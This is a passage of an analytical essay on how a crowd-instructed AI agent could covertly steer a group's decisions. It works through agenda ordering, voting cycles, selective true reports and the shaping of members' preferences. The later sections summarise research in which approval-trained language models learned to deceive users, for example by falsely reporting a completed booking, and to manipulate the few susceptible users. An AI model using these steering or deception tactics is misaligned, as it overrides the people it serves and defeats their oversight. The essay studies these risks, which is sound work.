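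Pettit and Christian List proved in 2002 that, for questions connected in this way, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions: accept any consistent set of answers from each member, give all members equal weight, settle each question only by the votes on that question, and always reach consistent conclusions. The association has to give up one of these conditions, and if the members haven't decided which, the agent will decide for them.

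### Does the association have a mind of its own?

If no member has made a mistake, perhaps the agent has manipulated the association itself. That would require the association to be something an agent can manipulate.

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that group agents exist over and above their members. They define an agent as something that has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and can act on both. A group can't do this reliably if it contradicts itself, and the playground votes show that following the majority on every question can lead to contradiction. To avoid this, the group may have to adopt a set of judgements that few or none of its members hold. Two groups with the same mix of opinions among their members can also reach different judgements because they use different procedures. List and Pettit conclude that the members' opinions alone can't explain what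 the group does, and that we should credit it with a mind of its own.

Moen accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. He shares List and Pettit's principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more mind to a system than we need to explain its behaviour, but he argues that individuals can explain all of that behaviour. In one example, a member of Bloc B writes the association's ballots. If she mainly wants to stop the repair, she puts only the repair to a vote. If she mainly wants the association to put on record that the playground is unsafe, she puts the reasons to a vote. In either case, we can explain the result by what she wanted.

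Ordinary members also have some control, because they can vote strategically. If Bloc B cares most about avoiding the expense, its members can answer that the playground is safe. The premise vote on safety then fails by 60 to 30, and so does the repair. If they answer honestly and the repair goes ahead, Moen infers that they cared more about the answer on safety than about the repair.

That inference assumes that the members know how their answers will combine. A member who tells an AI agent in a private interview that the swings look dangerous may not know that the agent will add her answer to other people's answers about cost and conclude that she has helped to authorise a repair. Her honest answer then doesn't reveal her priorities. Moen's reply to a related worry is also open to question. He grants that whoever sets the agenda may follow a fixed custom and make no use of the power, but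 says that the decision still has a crucial effect on the outcome. That is true, but if the person setting the agenda follows the custom without caring about the outcome, her wishes don't explain it.

Moen thinks group agents can still be a useful fiction. The fiction is a convenient shorthand, can make a group's decisions seem more legitimate, and helps people predict what groups will do. But it sometimes misdescribes the group. Suppose an inspector's report has convinced all 90 members that the playground is unsafe, and Blocs B and C vote "safe" to avoid paying to fix it. Someone who treats the association as an agent would have to say that it has failed to notice something obvious. An AI agent that took the vote as the members' sincere opinion might tell parents that the swings are safe.

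The disagreement matters less for judging an AI agent than it first appears, because on both views something outside the group has decided what the group does. If the association has its own mind, the agent influences how that mind reaches its judgements by choosing the questions. If it is only 90 people, then on Moen's account the explanation for the result lies with whoever set the agenda, and here that is the agent, which isn't a member.

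#### Loose crowds

A live stream's audience probably isn't a group agent even on List and Pettit's view, so it probably has no collective judgement for an AI agent to distort. It has no membership list, no goals that persist after the viewers change, and nobody responsible for noticing when its commands contradict those of a minute earlier. The BeeMe crowds at least shared a set of missions, but they had no procedure of their own for reconciling what they typed.

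The members of an unorganised crowd are still easy to steer, perhaps easier than those of an organised group, because no committee or standing rule gets in the way. If an AI agent turns their messages into consistent aims, the crowd may come to look like a group agent, but the AI will be doing most of the reasoning. It would be odd to call this manipulating the crowd's mind, since the AI supplies most of it.

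#### A test by prediction

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, set aside the question of what groups really are and ask when treating a group as one agent predicts its behaviour. They describe the group at two levels. The detailed description includes every member and her preferences. The simple one has a single agent with a single set of preferences, and a translation $\omega$ turns any change in the members' preferences into a change in the single agent's. In simplified notation, the group behaves as a collective agent if

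$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{members}}(q;\, \lambda) = \mathbb{P}_{\text{group}}(q;\, \omega(\lambda)),$$

where $\lambda$ is a change that somebody makes to the members' preferences and $q$ is what the group then does. Both descriptions have to give the same answer after the change as well as before it.

Jørgensen and colleagues tried this in a simulation of five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and disliked total world pollution. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and measured how well a model that treated each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels. They compared its predictions with a baseline that always predicted no change.

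| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median (the middle proposal wins) | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Whether a country behaves like an agent can depend on its voting rule. The random dictator's poor score calls for some caution, because its results vary by chance and even one person who decided by rolling dice would be hard to predict. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism.

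Their other example, which bears on how to inspect an AI agent, is an *actor-critic* system, a learning program with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks an action that the critic rates highly. The critic tries only to predict accurately and the actor tries only to score well with the critic, but together they pursue the reward. If one checks each part separately with the diagrams used to trace the association's approval ratings, neither appears to have an incentive to influence the state of the world that produces the reward, but the combined system does.

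A crowd that rates an agent and an agent that seeks high ratings might form a similar pair. Someone who inspected only the agent could then miss an incentive that arises from the two together.

### Changing how a group decides

An agent that picks one ballot question affects one decision, but it could have a more lasting effect by changing how the group makes decisions. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, say that outsiders can alter or design an organisation's decision-making procedures, its structure, and its *constitutive ends*, the goals that make it the kind of organisation it is.

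The example of a changed procedure works like the playground vote. A company has put its workers' safety first for years. Through no fault of the company's, an outside administrator takes charge and tells its production committee to vote on each measure separately. The committee considers cutting the safety engineers' hours, delaying maintenance, and raising output. Any two of these would be safe together, but all three would not. Each member votes for two, yet all three pass, and several workers die because of a combination that no member supported.

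To illustrate structure, they describe a mining company whose three departments can't communicate fast enough to notice that their separate cost cuts are together eroding the ground beside a dam. To illustrate ends, they describe a clothing company founded to treat its workers well. Its owners sell their shares to the public without consulting the company, which then has a legal duty to maximise profit and ends up using sweatshops. A fourth company is set up from the start to make a profit from phones, and can't do so without using conflict minerals in at least some of them.

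Collins and de Haan want to know whether organisations like these are morally responsible for what they do afterwards. They think so, and propose two conditions under which an agent, whether a person or a group, would escape responsibility entirely:

- Under the *Guarding Principle*, it escapes if it did everything one could reasonably expect to avoid manipulation, and the manipulation nevertheless directly caused the action.
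- Under the *Manipulation Principle*, it escapes if manipulation bypassed its control over its own deliberation, imposed procedures, structures or ends on it, and these determined the manner in which it acted.

The company with the safety committee meets neither condition. It could have written worker safety into its constitution, where no committee vote could override it. It also had to work out for itself how to carry out the three measures. Collins and de Haan expect more precaution from organisations than from individuals, because organisations are easier to manipulate, being made up of other agents. How much precaution to expect depends on the setting, what the organisation knew about the danger, how extreme the method was, and which of its own features the organisation knew were vulnerable.

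By that standard, the association seems to bear some blame if it let an agent trained by a lamp seller write its ballots and never asked how it wrote them. Collins and de Haan treat responsibility as a matter of degree, so the more precautions the association had taken, the less responsible it would be.

The Manipulation Principle is harder to apply to a crowd with an AI agent. A company whose procedures someone has altered remains responsible because its own staff still deliberate about what to do next. In the association, the agent that chose the questions also picks the contractor, agrees the price and pays the bill, so the members have nothing left to deliberate about. If the agent is an outsider, the association might not be responsible at all. If the agent is part of the association, as a treasurer would be, its deliberation may count as the association's own.

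None of this settles whether anybody has controlled the group. An association can be responsible for a bad decision and still have a justified complaint against whoever arranged it. Collins and de Haan use "manipulation" broadly, for influence that distorts or bypasses how an agent reaches decisions. The administrator in their example had seen the new procedure work well elsewhere and may have had no idea what it would lead to. Covert control is narrower because it requires steering that serves an aim.

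### Whoever orders the votes

The playground problem disappears if the members vote only on what to do. But those votes can conflict too. Suppose the blocs rank the three projects like this:

- Bloc A: garden, lighting, playground.
- Bloc B: lighting, playground, garden.
- Bloc C: playground, garden, lighting.

Blocs A and C prefer the garden to lighting, so the garden wins by 60 to 30. Blocs A and B prefer lighting to the playground, and Blocs B and C prefer the playground to the garden, again by 60 to 30. Each project loses to another. This is a *voting cycle*, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

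The association decides in two rounds. Two projects compete, and the winner faces the third.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if members vote sincerely | Winner if members all think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden or lighting | Winner or playground | Playground | Lighting |
| Lighting or playground | Winner or garden | Garden | Playground |
| Playground or garden | Winner or lighting | Lighting | Garden |

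If members vote sincerely, whichever project the agent holds back until the second round will win. An agent that wants lamps can get them by pairing the playground against the garden in the first round.

Members who know everyone's rankings can do better for themselves by voting strategically. Under the first order, Bloc A can see that its favourite, the garden, would beat lighting and then lose to the playground, which Bloc A likes least. So it votes for lighting in the first round, and lighting then beats the playground. Moen mentions that strategic voting has been called the "flip side" of agenda control, because it can weaken whoever sets the agenda. But here each of the three orders produces a different winner even when members vote strategically, so an agent that expects them to think ahead can still control the result by choosing a different order.

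The members may not know each other's rankings. A human chair would have to guess them from gossip and shows of hands, but an agent that has interviewed all 90 members knows them and can instantly work out which order of votes would produce a given outcome.

Cycles of this kind may not be common. If three blocs ranked three projects at random, the chance of a cycle would be 12 in 216, or about 6 percent. If the members differ only over how much to spend on one thing, and each prefers amounts closer to her ideal, cycles can't occur, because no amount can beat the one the middle voter wants.

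#### McKelvey's theorem

The situation is very different when a group must settle two amounts at once, such as numbers of benches and lamps. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority votes between options that are points in a space of two or more dimensions. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. McKelvey proved that if every option can be beaten by some other option, then a series of votes can lead from any option to any other, with each new option beating the last. An unbeatable option exists only when the voters' ideal points are arranged in an unusually balanced way around one point.

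In the association, for example, Bloc A wants 8 benches and 8 lamps, Bloc B wants 12 benches and 8 lamps, and Bloc C wants 10 benches and 12 lamps. The current plan is 10 benches and 9 lamps. The table gives the squared distance from each plan to each bloc's ideal, so lower numbers are better.

| Plan | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 benches, 9 lamps (current plan) | 5 | 5 | 9 |
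| 8 benches, 10 lamps | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 12 benches, 12 lamps | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 benches, 5 lamps | 13 | 13 | 49 |

Each plan beats the one above it by 60 to 30. Blocs A and C support the first change, Blocs B and C the second, and Blocs A and B the third. After three votes the association has 5 lamps, though no bloc wanted fewer than 8, and every member is worse off than under the original plan.

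This works only if the agent can propose anything and stop the voting when it likes, because one more vote would restore the original plan unanimously. The members must also judge each proposal without considering where the series is heading. McKelvey's theorem proves that such a series of proposals exists, but not that anyone could lead a real group through it. A rule guaranteeing a final vote on the original plan would have prevented this outcome.

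#### Riker on manipulation

The political scientist William Riker made this kind of steering central to his account of politics. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he distinguished rhetoric, or winning by persuading people, from *heresthetic*, or winning by arranging the situation so that people choose to vote your way, or have to, without changing their minds. The three main methods he described are controlling the agenda, voting strategically, and introducing a new consideration that divides an existing majority.

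One of Riker's examples comes from a letter by Pliny the Younger, who presided over a Roman Senate debate about the freed slaves of a consul who had died in suspicious circumstances. Some senators wanted to acquit them, some to banish them, and some to execute them. Pliny favoured acquittal, which had the most supporters, so he arranged a single three-way vote instead of a first vote on guilt. But the senators who wanted execution then dropped their proposal and backed banishment, which won, as Riker reads the letter.

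The association's agent could use Pliny's idea even without a cycle. Suppose 60 members want a garden and 30 want lighting, and the option with the most votes wins. The agent lists lighting alongside a rose garden, vegetable plots and a wildflower meadow, and could say that it was only offering people more choice. If the garden supporters divide evenly, each garden gets 20 votes and lighting wins with 30, although any of the gardens would have beaten lighting by 60 to 30 if it had been the only garden listed.

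Riker drew a larger conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). Since results depend on procedures and on who exploits them, he argued, we can't treat an election result as the will of the people. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare in real politics and that Riker's historical cases don't support his argument. If Riker is right, an agent that picks a winner from a cycle hasn't overridden what the association wanted, because there was no such thing, but it has still decided what the association got. The notion of covert control depends only on what the crowd would otherwise have instructed, so it applies even if the crowd has no true will.

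### An experiment that began in a flying club

Plott and Levine (1978) explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that they had a practical reason to study agendas. They belonged to a large flying club that was going to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about which was best. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

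In the voting process they studied, people vote between sets of options, and each vote eliminates part of the list. The same people with the same opinions can reach different results if they use a different rule of thumb to choose between sets, so predicting the votes requires knowing which rule they use. Suppose the association, with the cyclical rankings above, first decides between "a playground" and "something for adults", meaning the garden or lighting. If members vote for the set containing their favourite, the adults' set wins by 60 to 30, and the garden then beats lighting. If they vote against the set containing the project they like least, Blocs B and C both choose the playground, which wins at once.

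Plott and Levine's model therefore treats each member as following one of several rules with some probability. It predicts what a group is likely to do without predicting each vote. They tested their approach in experiments with committees and concluded that the club's decision could not be dismissed as an accident. They wrote that within some range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

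A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), points out that the earlier experiments had severely restricted conversation among committee members, so the agenda's power was clear only under that condition. People who can talk may notice how the agenda affects the outcome and agree to vote against it.

That limit is less reassuring for a crowd-instructed agent than for a club meeting, because members who each exchange private messages with the agent are close to the conditions in which agenda control clearly worked. The agent may also be the only participant that has heard from everyone.

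Talking won't necessarily make members punish whoever sets the agenda, either. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. In some committees, a chair chose the order. Members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, and chairs arranged the order to benefit themselves. Other members punished the chairs only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. An agent that helps people with their own requests might earn similar tolerance. Both lines of research studied people setting agendas for other people, so they show that members can be vulnerable to this kind of control, but not that AI agents exercise it.

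### True information that leaves everyone worse off

The agent doesn't need to control the questions if it can choose what to tell people. In the following example, everything it tells them is true and useful to them.

A contractor offers the association a deal that will cost each member of one bloc 3 and benefit each member of the other two blocs by 1. All three blocs are equally likely to be the one that loses, and nobody knows which it will be. Each member's expected result is

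$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-3) = -\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Everyone votes against the deal and gets 0.

Now suppose the agent investigates and truthfully announces which bloc will lose. The other two blocs have 60 votes and each of their members gains 1, so the deal passes, whichever bloc the agent names. So before the announcement, every member can expect to lose a third of a unit, even though the report is certain to be accurate. Over twelve such deals, if the losses fall evenly, each member gains 1 eight times and loses 3 four times, ending the year 4 units worse off.

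No member has made a mistake. Those who vote for the deal understand it better than before, and voting for it is in their interest. The harm comes from combining the information with majority rule, because each majority learns that the loss will fall on someone else.

"Persuading Voters" (2016), by Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara, models this kind of influence. A politician wants voters to approve a proposal and has no private information about it. She chooses what public evidence to produce, for example by commissioning a particular study, before anyone knows the result. The voters understand how she designed it, draw the correct conclusions from what it finds, and vote. The paper shows that unless approval must be unanimous, she can exploit differences among the voters by designing evidence whose possible results win over different coalitions. Under simple majority rule, her influence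 might leave a majority of voters strictly worse off, although information often helps voters. The deals above are much simpler than the general model, but in both, each possible finding persuades a different majority.

Alonso and Câmara also give conditions under which a majority of voters would prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule, because the politician would then have to supply more informative evidence. In the illustration, a rule requiring more than two thirds of the votes would block the deal. But the same rule would let one bloc stop a deal that left its members worse off by 1 and everyone else better off by 3, even though everyone in the group would have wanted that deal before knowing who would lose.

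### When this is covert control

In each example, the agent's choice of question, order or report can decide the outcome. Whether that amounts to covert control depends on whose aim the choice served and what the members knew about it, and neither can be inferred from the votes alone.

Suppose the agent puts the playground against the garden first because its developer earns a commission on lamps. If the commission had been on playgrounds, the agent would have started with the garden against lighting. The members can all see the order of the votes, and perhaps nobody has hidden the commission. But they don't know that another order would have given a different winner, or that the agent chose this one so that lighting would win. This seems enough to make the control covert. It works because 90 people assume the order is a routine matter.

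The agent could truthfully reply that it had to use some order, and the members can't complain merely because the order affected the result. If the secretary had put the projects in alphabetical order, the garden would have faced lighting first and the playground would have won. That wouldn't have been a takeover of the association, because the secretary would have used the same order whatever the members' rankings were. The agent looked at the rankings first and chose the order that suited the commission, so the need for some order doesn't explain why the playground was in the first vote.

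If votes must be taken in some order, there is no neutral vote to compare with the real one, so it is unclear what it means for the agent to have decided the outcome. One workable approach is to compare the result with what would have happened under an order chosen without regard to who would win, such as alphabetical order, long-standing custom or a random draw. When majority preferences form a cycle, these orders may produce different winners, so the comparison can't identify what the members "really" wanted, but it can show that the result depended on the agent's choice.

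The agent could also point out, correctly, that the members had agreed to decide by majority vote in two rounds. The losing blocs can't reject that rule just because they lost. But they accepted it as a way to settle disagreements among themselves. It doesn't follow that they agreed to let the agent read everyone's private rankings and pick an order to suit the lamp seller. If they had told the agent that it could choose the order for any reason it liked, including its developer's profit, their complaint would be much weaker, and it would be hard to call the control covert.

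Without such explicit permission, much depends on whether the members could contest the order. They would need to hear it before voting, have enough time to object, have somebody other than the agent to hear the objection, and know what was at stake. Most people would learn very little from hearing "Playground or garden first, then the winner against lighting." They would have something to object to if they heard "If you all vote for your real preferences, lighting will win under this order, and each of the other projects would win under a different one."

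A vote on the order might not help. If the members know where each order leads, each bloc will rank the orders the same way it ranks the projects, and the cycle will return. Riker argued that, in institutions generally, disagreements about outcomes reappear as disagreements about rules. The members do better to choose a method before anyone has collected their rankings, as with the rule for combining their messages. Even if they don't, by arguing openly about the order they would at least discover that the agent had been making the decision.

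An agent could similarly defend its choice to ask about the playground's safety rather than its repair. If the association's minutes record that it votes on reasons first, the agent is following instructions when it asks about safety, even if the result surprises everyone. If it asks about reasons only when that will lead to more spending, it is probably pursuing its own aim or its developer's. A single decision can't distinguish the two, but a preference for spending would start to show over ten decisions.

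True reports are the hardest case, because members usually want to know how a deal will affect them, and an agent that kept quiet would be withholding the information it was meant to find. If members have asked the agent to report everything relevant and it does so for every deal, its reports serve their aim. They may still lose money, but a different voting rule would help them more than a different agent. An agent that named the losing bloc only for deals on which its developer earned a commission would be different, even though each report would still be true and each voter well informed. The members could discover the pattern only by comparing the deals the agent had investigated with the ones it had let fail.

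## When an agent shapes the wishes it then obeys

An agent that chooses the order of the votes changes the outcome without changing what the members want. An agent that writes to the members every week can also change their wishes, and then follow the new wishes exactly. Preferences are *endogenous* when they come partly from the process or agent that is supposed to carry them out. Endogenous preferences weaken the most natural defence of a crowd-instructed agent, that it only does what people want.

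The argument against that defence is short:

1. Doing what a crowd wants justifies an agent's action only if those wishes are the crowd's own.
2. The agent helps to form the wishes.
3. Wishes that the agent helped to form may not be the crowd's own.
4. So the agent's obedience does not, by itself, justify what it did.

Premise 1 is slightly too strong. Suppose the lamp seller runs an advertising campaign without the agent's help, and sixteen members change their minds. Most people would still want the agent to follow the vote, because otherwise it would have to decide which members' opinions were genuine. Obedience therefore has some value wherever the wishes came from, because it stops the agent from replacing the members' judgement with its own. An agent that ran the campaign itself can't use this defence, because its judgement had already affected the vote.

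The evidence for premise 2 is strong. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form preferences only when asked for them. Their stated preferences can depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. People also tend to think better of an option once they have picked it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A member whose child uses a wheelchair probably knows what she thinks about the paths, whatever the agent asks. A member who has never thought about lamps may form a view while answering the agent's first question, and then like lamps more because she voted for them.

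In *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, Druckman (2013) argues that researchers who study whether governments follow public opinion mostly treat that opinion as fixed, although others have shown for decades that politicians and the media shape it. Chris Ellis, reviewing a 2015 book by Druckman and Lawrence Jacobs, makes the same criticism of research on whose views American policymakers represent.

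Druckman argues that a large group's total judgment is often biased, in reply to researchers who hope that individual errors cancel out. If 90 members of the association misjudge the risk of a fall independently, some will guess too high and some too low, and the average may be about right. But if all 90 have read the same alarming summary, they will err in the same direction, and adding members won't help.

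Premise 3 needs the word "may" because outside influences shape every wish. The members got their views on gardens from parents, neighbours and television. If outside influence were enough to make a wish somebody else's, nobody would have wishes of their own. So the argument succeeds, but it shows only that somebody has to look at how the agent shaped the wishes, not which ways of shaping them are acceptable.

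### Representatives who form opinion

Elected politicians had this problem long before AI agents did. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls the traditional model "promissory" representation: candidates make promises, and voters later check whether they kept them. The paper also describes several alternatives, including *anticipatory* representation, in which politicians try to please the voters they will face at the next election, and so act on wishes that people may not have yet.

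The association's agent might buy solar lamps in March because it expects the members to approve of them in December. It may prove right because it predicted their opinions correctly or because it changed them in the months between. It may have changed them by educating the members, for instance by telling them what a fall did to an elderly neighbour, or by manipulating them. Its approval rating in December would be the same in all these cases. Mansbridge argues that the newer forms of representation don't meet the standards of accountability designed for promises. She would judge them by how well the political system as a whole lets people deliberate, as well as by how each representative relates to her own constituents.

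One common way to separate education from manipulation is to ask whether the change was in people's interests. Druckman describes manipulation as moving people's preferences against their interests, but warns that interests are hard to define. Perhaps the best-known proposal defines them as whatever people would want if they had full information. This helps when members are wrong about the price of lamps, but it helps less when a member knows all the facts and is unsure how much to care about beauty compared with safety. The agent may also be the members' main source of information.

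Mansbridge's later work suggests a different remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she contrasts monitoring representatives and using rewards and punishments to control them with selecting people who already want what their constituents want. Representatives selected this way still have to explain themselves, ideally in a conversation where both sides ask questions and check whether they still agree. An agent that learns from approval ratings is an extreme case of control by reward, which gives it a reason to influence the members' opinions. An agent that already shared the members' aims would have much less reason to do so. But finding out what an AI model is aiming at is much harder than checking a neighbour's record before electing her treasurer.

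#### Polls that change only the wording

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro studied politicians who listened carefully to the public without intending to follow it. They started from the puzzle that Americans seemed to believe both that politicians pander to the polls and that they ignore the public in favour of special interests. As Hill explains in *Another nail in Democracy’s coffin*, Jacobs and Shapiro reconciled these beliefs with the ideas of "crafted talk" and "simulated responsiveness". Politicians study public opinion to find the words that will sell a policy they have already chosen.

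An agent that interviews every member learns what it would need to shape their wishes. Suppose the interviews show that parents worry about dark paths and pensioners worry about costs. An agent that serves the members would use these answers to decide between lamps and a garden, while an agent that has already settled on lamps would use them to write to parents about safety and to pensioners about energy-saving bulbs. Both agents get better at their work the more they listen, but only with the first could the members' answers change the project and not just the letters about it.

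#### Disch on mobilising people

In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), the political theorist Lisa Disch argues that it is a mistake to expect a public to know what it wants before anyone represents it. She starts from the dilemma that people form coherent preferences with the help of messages from politicians competing for advantage, and those same messages leave them open to manipulation. Disch blames this dilemma on what scholars expect of democracy, not on a failing of mass politics.

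Disch argues that representatives help to create their constituencies by telling people what a conflict is about and who is on their side. She calls this "constituency effects" in her later book, *Making Constituencies*. She gave the example of leaded petrol in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022). Americans in the 1970s did not start worrying about lead in their petrol on their own. Others raised the issue and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded. Few people would now say this wronged drivers.

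Disch also opposes waiting for people to organise themselves, because she thinks the wealthy do so most readily, when they feel their property is under threat. An association whose agent never suggested anything might similarly end up serving the members with the most time to write to the agent.

Disch judges representation by its *reflexivity*, meaning how well the whole system lets people contest and revise what representatives claim about them. When the agent reports that "members are worried about the paths", the report may help cause that worry. By her standard, this influence can be legitimate, provided members can dispute the report, circulate a different one and get the agent to change course.

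The interviewer asked Disch what a manipulator does differently if representatives always shape the wishes they serve. She said she was "willing to tolerate more of what might look like manipulation" than people who expect constituencies to form by themselves, but she gave the Iraq war as an example of what she would not accept. Drawing on an article by the journalist Mark Danner, she said that American and British leaders had decided to go to war and then acted as if they were still investigating whether to, which she thought was worse than lying. She considered the Occupy movement's slogan "We are the 99%" literally false, but she defended it because it drew attention to a real problem with inequality and got people involved.

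So Disch's objection is to pretence about how a decision is being made. That rules out an agent that signs a contract for lamps and then consults the members about lighting. It doesn't obviously rule out an agent that campaigns for lamps, holds a real vote, and would have bought a garden if the garden had won. For that case, she has to rely on reflexivity, which requires somebody to contest the agent's claims. American politicians face opponents and reporters eager to dispute what they say about voters. The association has one agent, which both writes the newsletter and records the replies. Disch's theory would give the members a reason to find a second source of summaries before trusting the first.

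Disch says that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them. An agent with no creativity could not have suggested unleaded petrol. But people can at least see a politician's creativity in a speech or a slogan, while an agent's may consist of small differences between 90 private messages.

### Making a crowd easier to please

An agent may change people's wishes even if it has no message of its own. Suppose the association's agent learns from members' approval. Spending on the garden pleases 60 percent of members in every round. A round of campaigning for lighting pleases only 40 percent, but after that, spending on lighting pleases 90 percent.

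| Rounds the agent plans for | Total approval, garden throughout | Total approval, campaign and then lighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

Over ten rounds, the campaign earns 0.4 once and 0.9 nine times, for a total of 8.5. An agent campaigns if it plans for two or more rounds, but leaves the members' wishes as they are if it plans for only one. It would campaign for a car park instead of lighting if that led to 95 percent approval, because changing the members' wishes is useful to it only as a way to make them easier to please.

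The agent need not value the future very highly, either. Suppose it expects to work for the association indefinitely and counts approval in each round at a fraction $\gamma$ of approval in the round before. The campaign is then worthwhile if

$$0.4 + 0.9(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) > 0.6(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots),$$

which holds whenever $\gamma$ is greater than 0.4. An agent could value the next round at half of this one and still campaign.

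#### Learners that change their own data

This is a case of what David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike called *auto-induced distributional shift* in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). It occurs when a machine learning system's outputs change the distribution of its future inputs. A recommender does this when the videos it shows affect who comes back and what they want to watch. Developers often train such systems as if this distribution were fixed.

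Making each agent short-sighted may not be enough. Krueger and colleagues tested learners on simple problems in which an action lowers a learner's reward now but raises it in the next round, so a short-sighted learner should refuse it. When they added an outer process that compared learners and adjusted them by their results, the learners sometimes took the action. The same could happen if a developer placed ten short-sighted agents in ten associations for ten rounds and copied the most popular one. If one agent happened to campaign in the first round, it would finish with 8.5, compared with 6.0 for the others, and the developer would copy it without knowing why it had done so well.

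Their remedy was to rotate the learners among environments. Suppose each of the ten agents spends one round in each association. The agent that campaigns gets 0.4 for that round and 0.6 in each of the other nine, for a total of 5.8. The other nine agents get 0.9 when they later visit the converted association and 0.6 in each of their other rounds, for a total of 6.3, so the campaigner now comes last. Rotation works only if the associations are separate. If their members all read the same website, a campaign in one association would change opinion in the others, and the campaigner would benefit again.

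#### Rewards that the agent can influence

Rotation takes away the benefit of changing people, but doesn't say whether changing them was bad. Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues took up that question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the standard mathematical model of a learning agent, the reward function is fixed. In theirs, the person's current preferences $\theta_t$ determine the reward in each round, and the agent's action $a_t$ can affect the preferences in the next one:

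$$\text{total reward} = \sum_t r_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} \text{ depends on } \theta_t, s_t \text{ and } a_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world.

When preferences can change, there is no longer one obvious total to maximise. In the association, somebody has to decide which wishes to judge each round by.

| Wishes used to judge all ten rounds | Garden throughout | Campaign and then lighting |
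|---|---|---|
| Those the members started with | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Those they have at the time | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Those they end up with | 6.0 | 9.0 |

(The table counts the campaign round as a round of lighting, which pleased 40 percent at first and 90 percent later.) The agent acts the same way in all three rows, yet its conduct counts as either a clear failure or a clear success.

According to Kanwal and Tran's summary, Carroll, Foote and colleagues found that familiar training methods already make this choice implicitly. Methods that learn from demonstrations favour people's early preferences. Training on human ratings favours the judgements people make after the interaction, and recommenders favour whatever engages people at the moment. A developer who picks a training method for convenience may therefore be deciding which of the members' wishes count.

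#### An agent that prefers a divided crowd

An approval-seeking agent would like its crowd to agree, but an agent or owner that wants particular decisions might prefer the crowd to be split. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for its policies, can pay to change people's minds, and doesn't know which policy it will want next. The cost rises steeply with the number of people the elite has to convert at once.

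Suppose 72 members favour the garden and 18 favour lighting. The developer earns a commission on plants this month, and next month is equally likely to earn one on plants or lamps. To get lighting through next month, the agent would have to convert 27 members, creating a 45–45 tie that it may break. If the effort required is the square of the number converted, waiting until next month takes 27² = 729 units with a probability of one half, or about 365 on average. Converting nine members now takes 81 units, and converting the other 18 next month takes 324 if needed, for an average total of 243. So the agent does best to turn nine members against the project it currently wants. The garden still wins this month by 63 to 27, and getting lighting through later would take less effort.

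Kunievsky proves that a single elite of this kind either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split. But if two elites with opposite aims alternate in power, each may push opinion to a level that the other would find hard to reverse, because a rival can easily win over an evenly divided public. Competition can therefore make opinions harder to change, which is a problem for the idea that competing representatives protect the public.

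The model is theoretical, uses no data on real campaigns, and reduces persuasion to a cost per convert. It also applies to benevolent elites, who may want to persuade people of something that is good for them. Still, it shows that a wish to control decisions and a wish for approval can push a crowd in opposite directions.

### Training on what users like

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, was an early test of whether real training produces such behaviour. They trained small language models to earn good ratings from users simulated by another language model, in settings that included therapy-like chats, help with bookings and questions about politics. The models reliably learned to get good ratings by harmful means. In the booking task, for example, a model would claim that a booking had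 gone through when it hadn't.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Two percent of the association is about two members, and if two members switch sides, a vote of 46 to 44 becomes 44 to 46. An examiner posing as an ordinary member would probably see nothing unusual. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

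Williams and colleagues chose how susceptible the simulated users were, so their figures don't show how many real people would respond the same way. The models are also old and small by today's standards. The experiment rewarded models for ratings of conversations, so it didn't test whether an agent would give up approval in one round to change what people want in later ones. It does show that a model trained on ratings can find a weakness that only a few users have, without anyone telling it to look for one.

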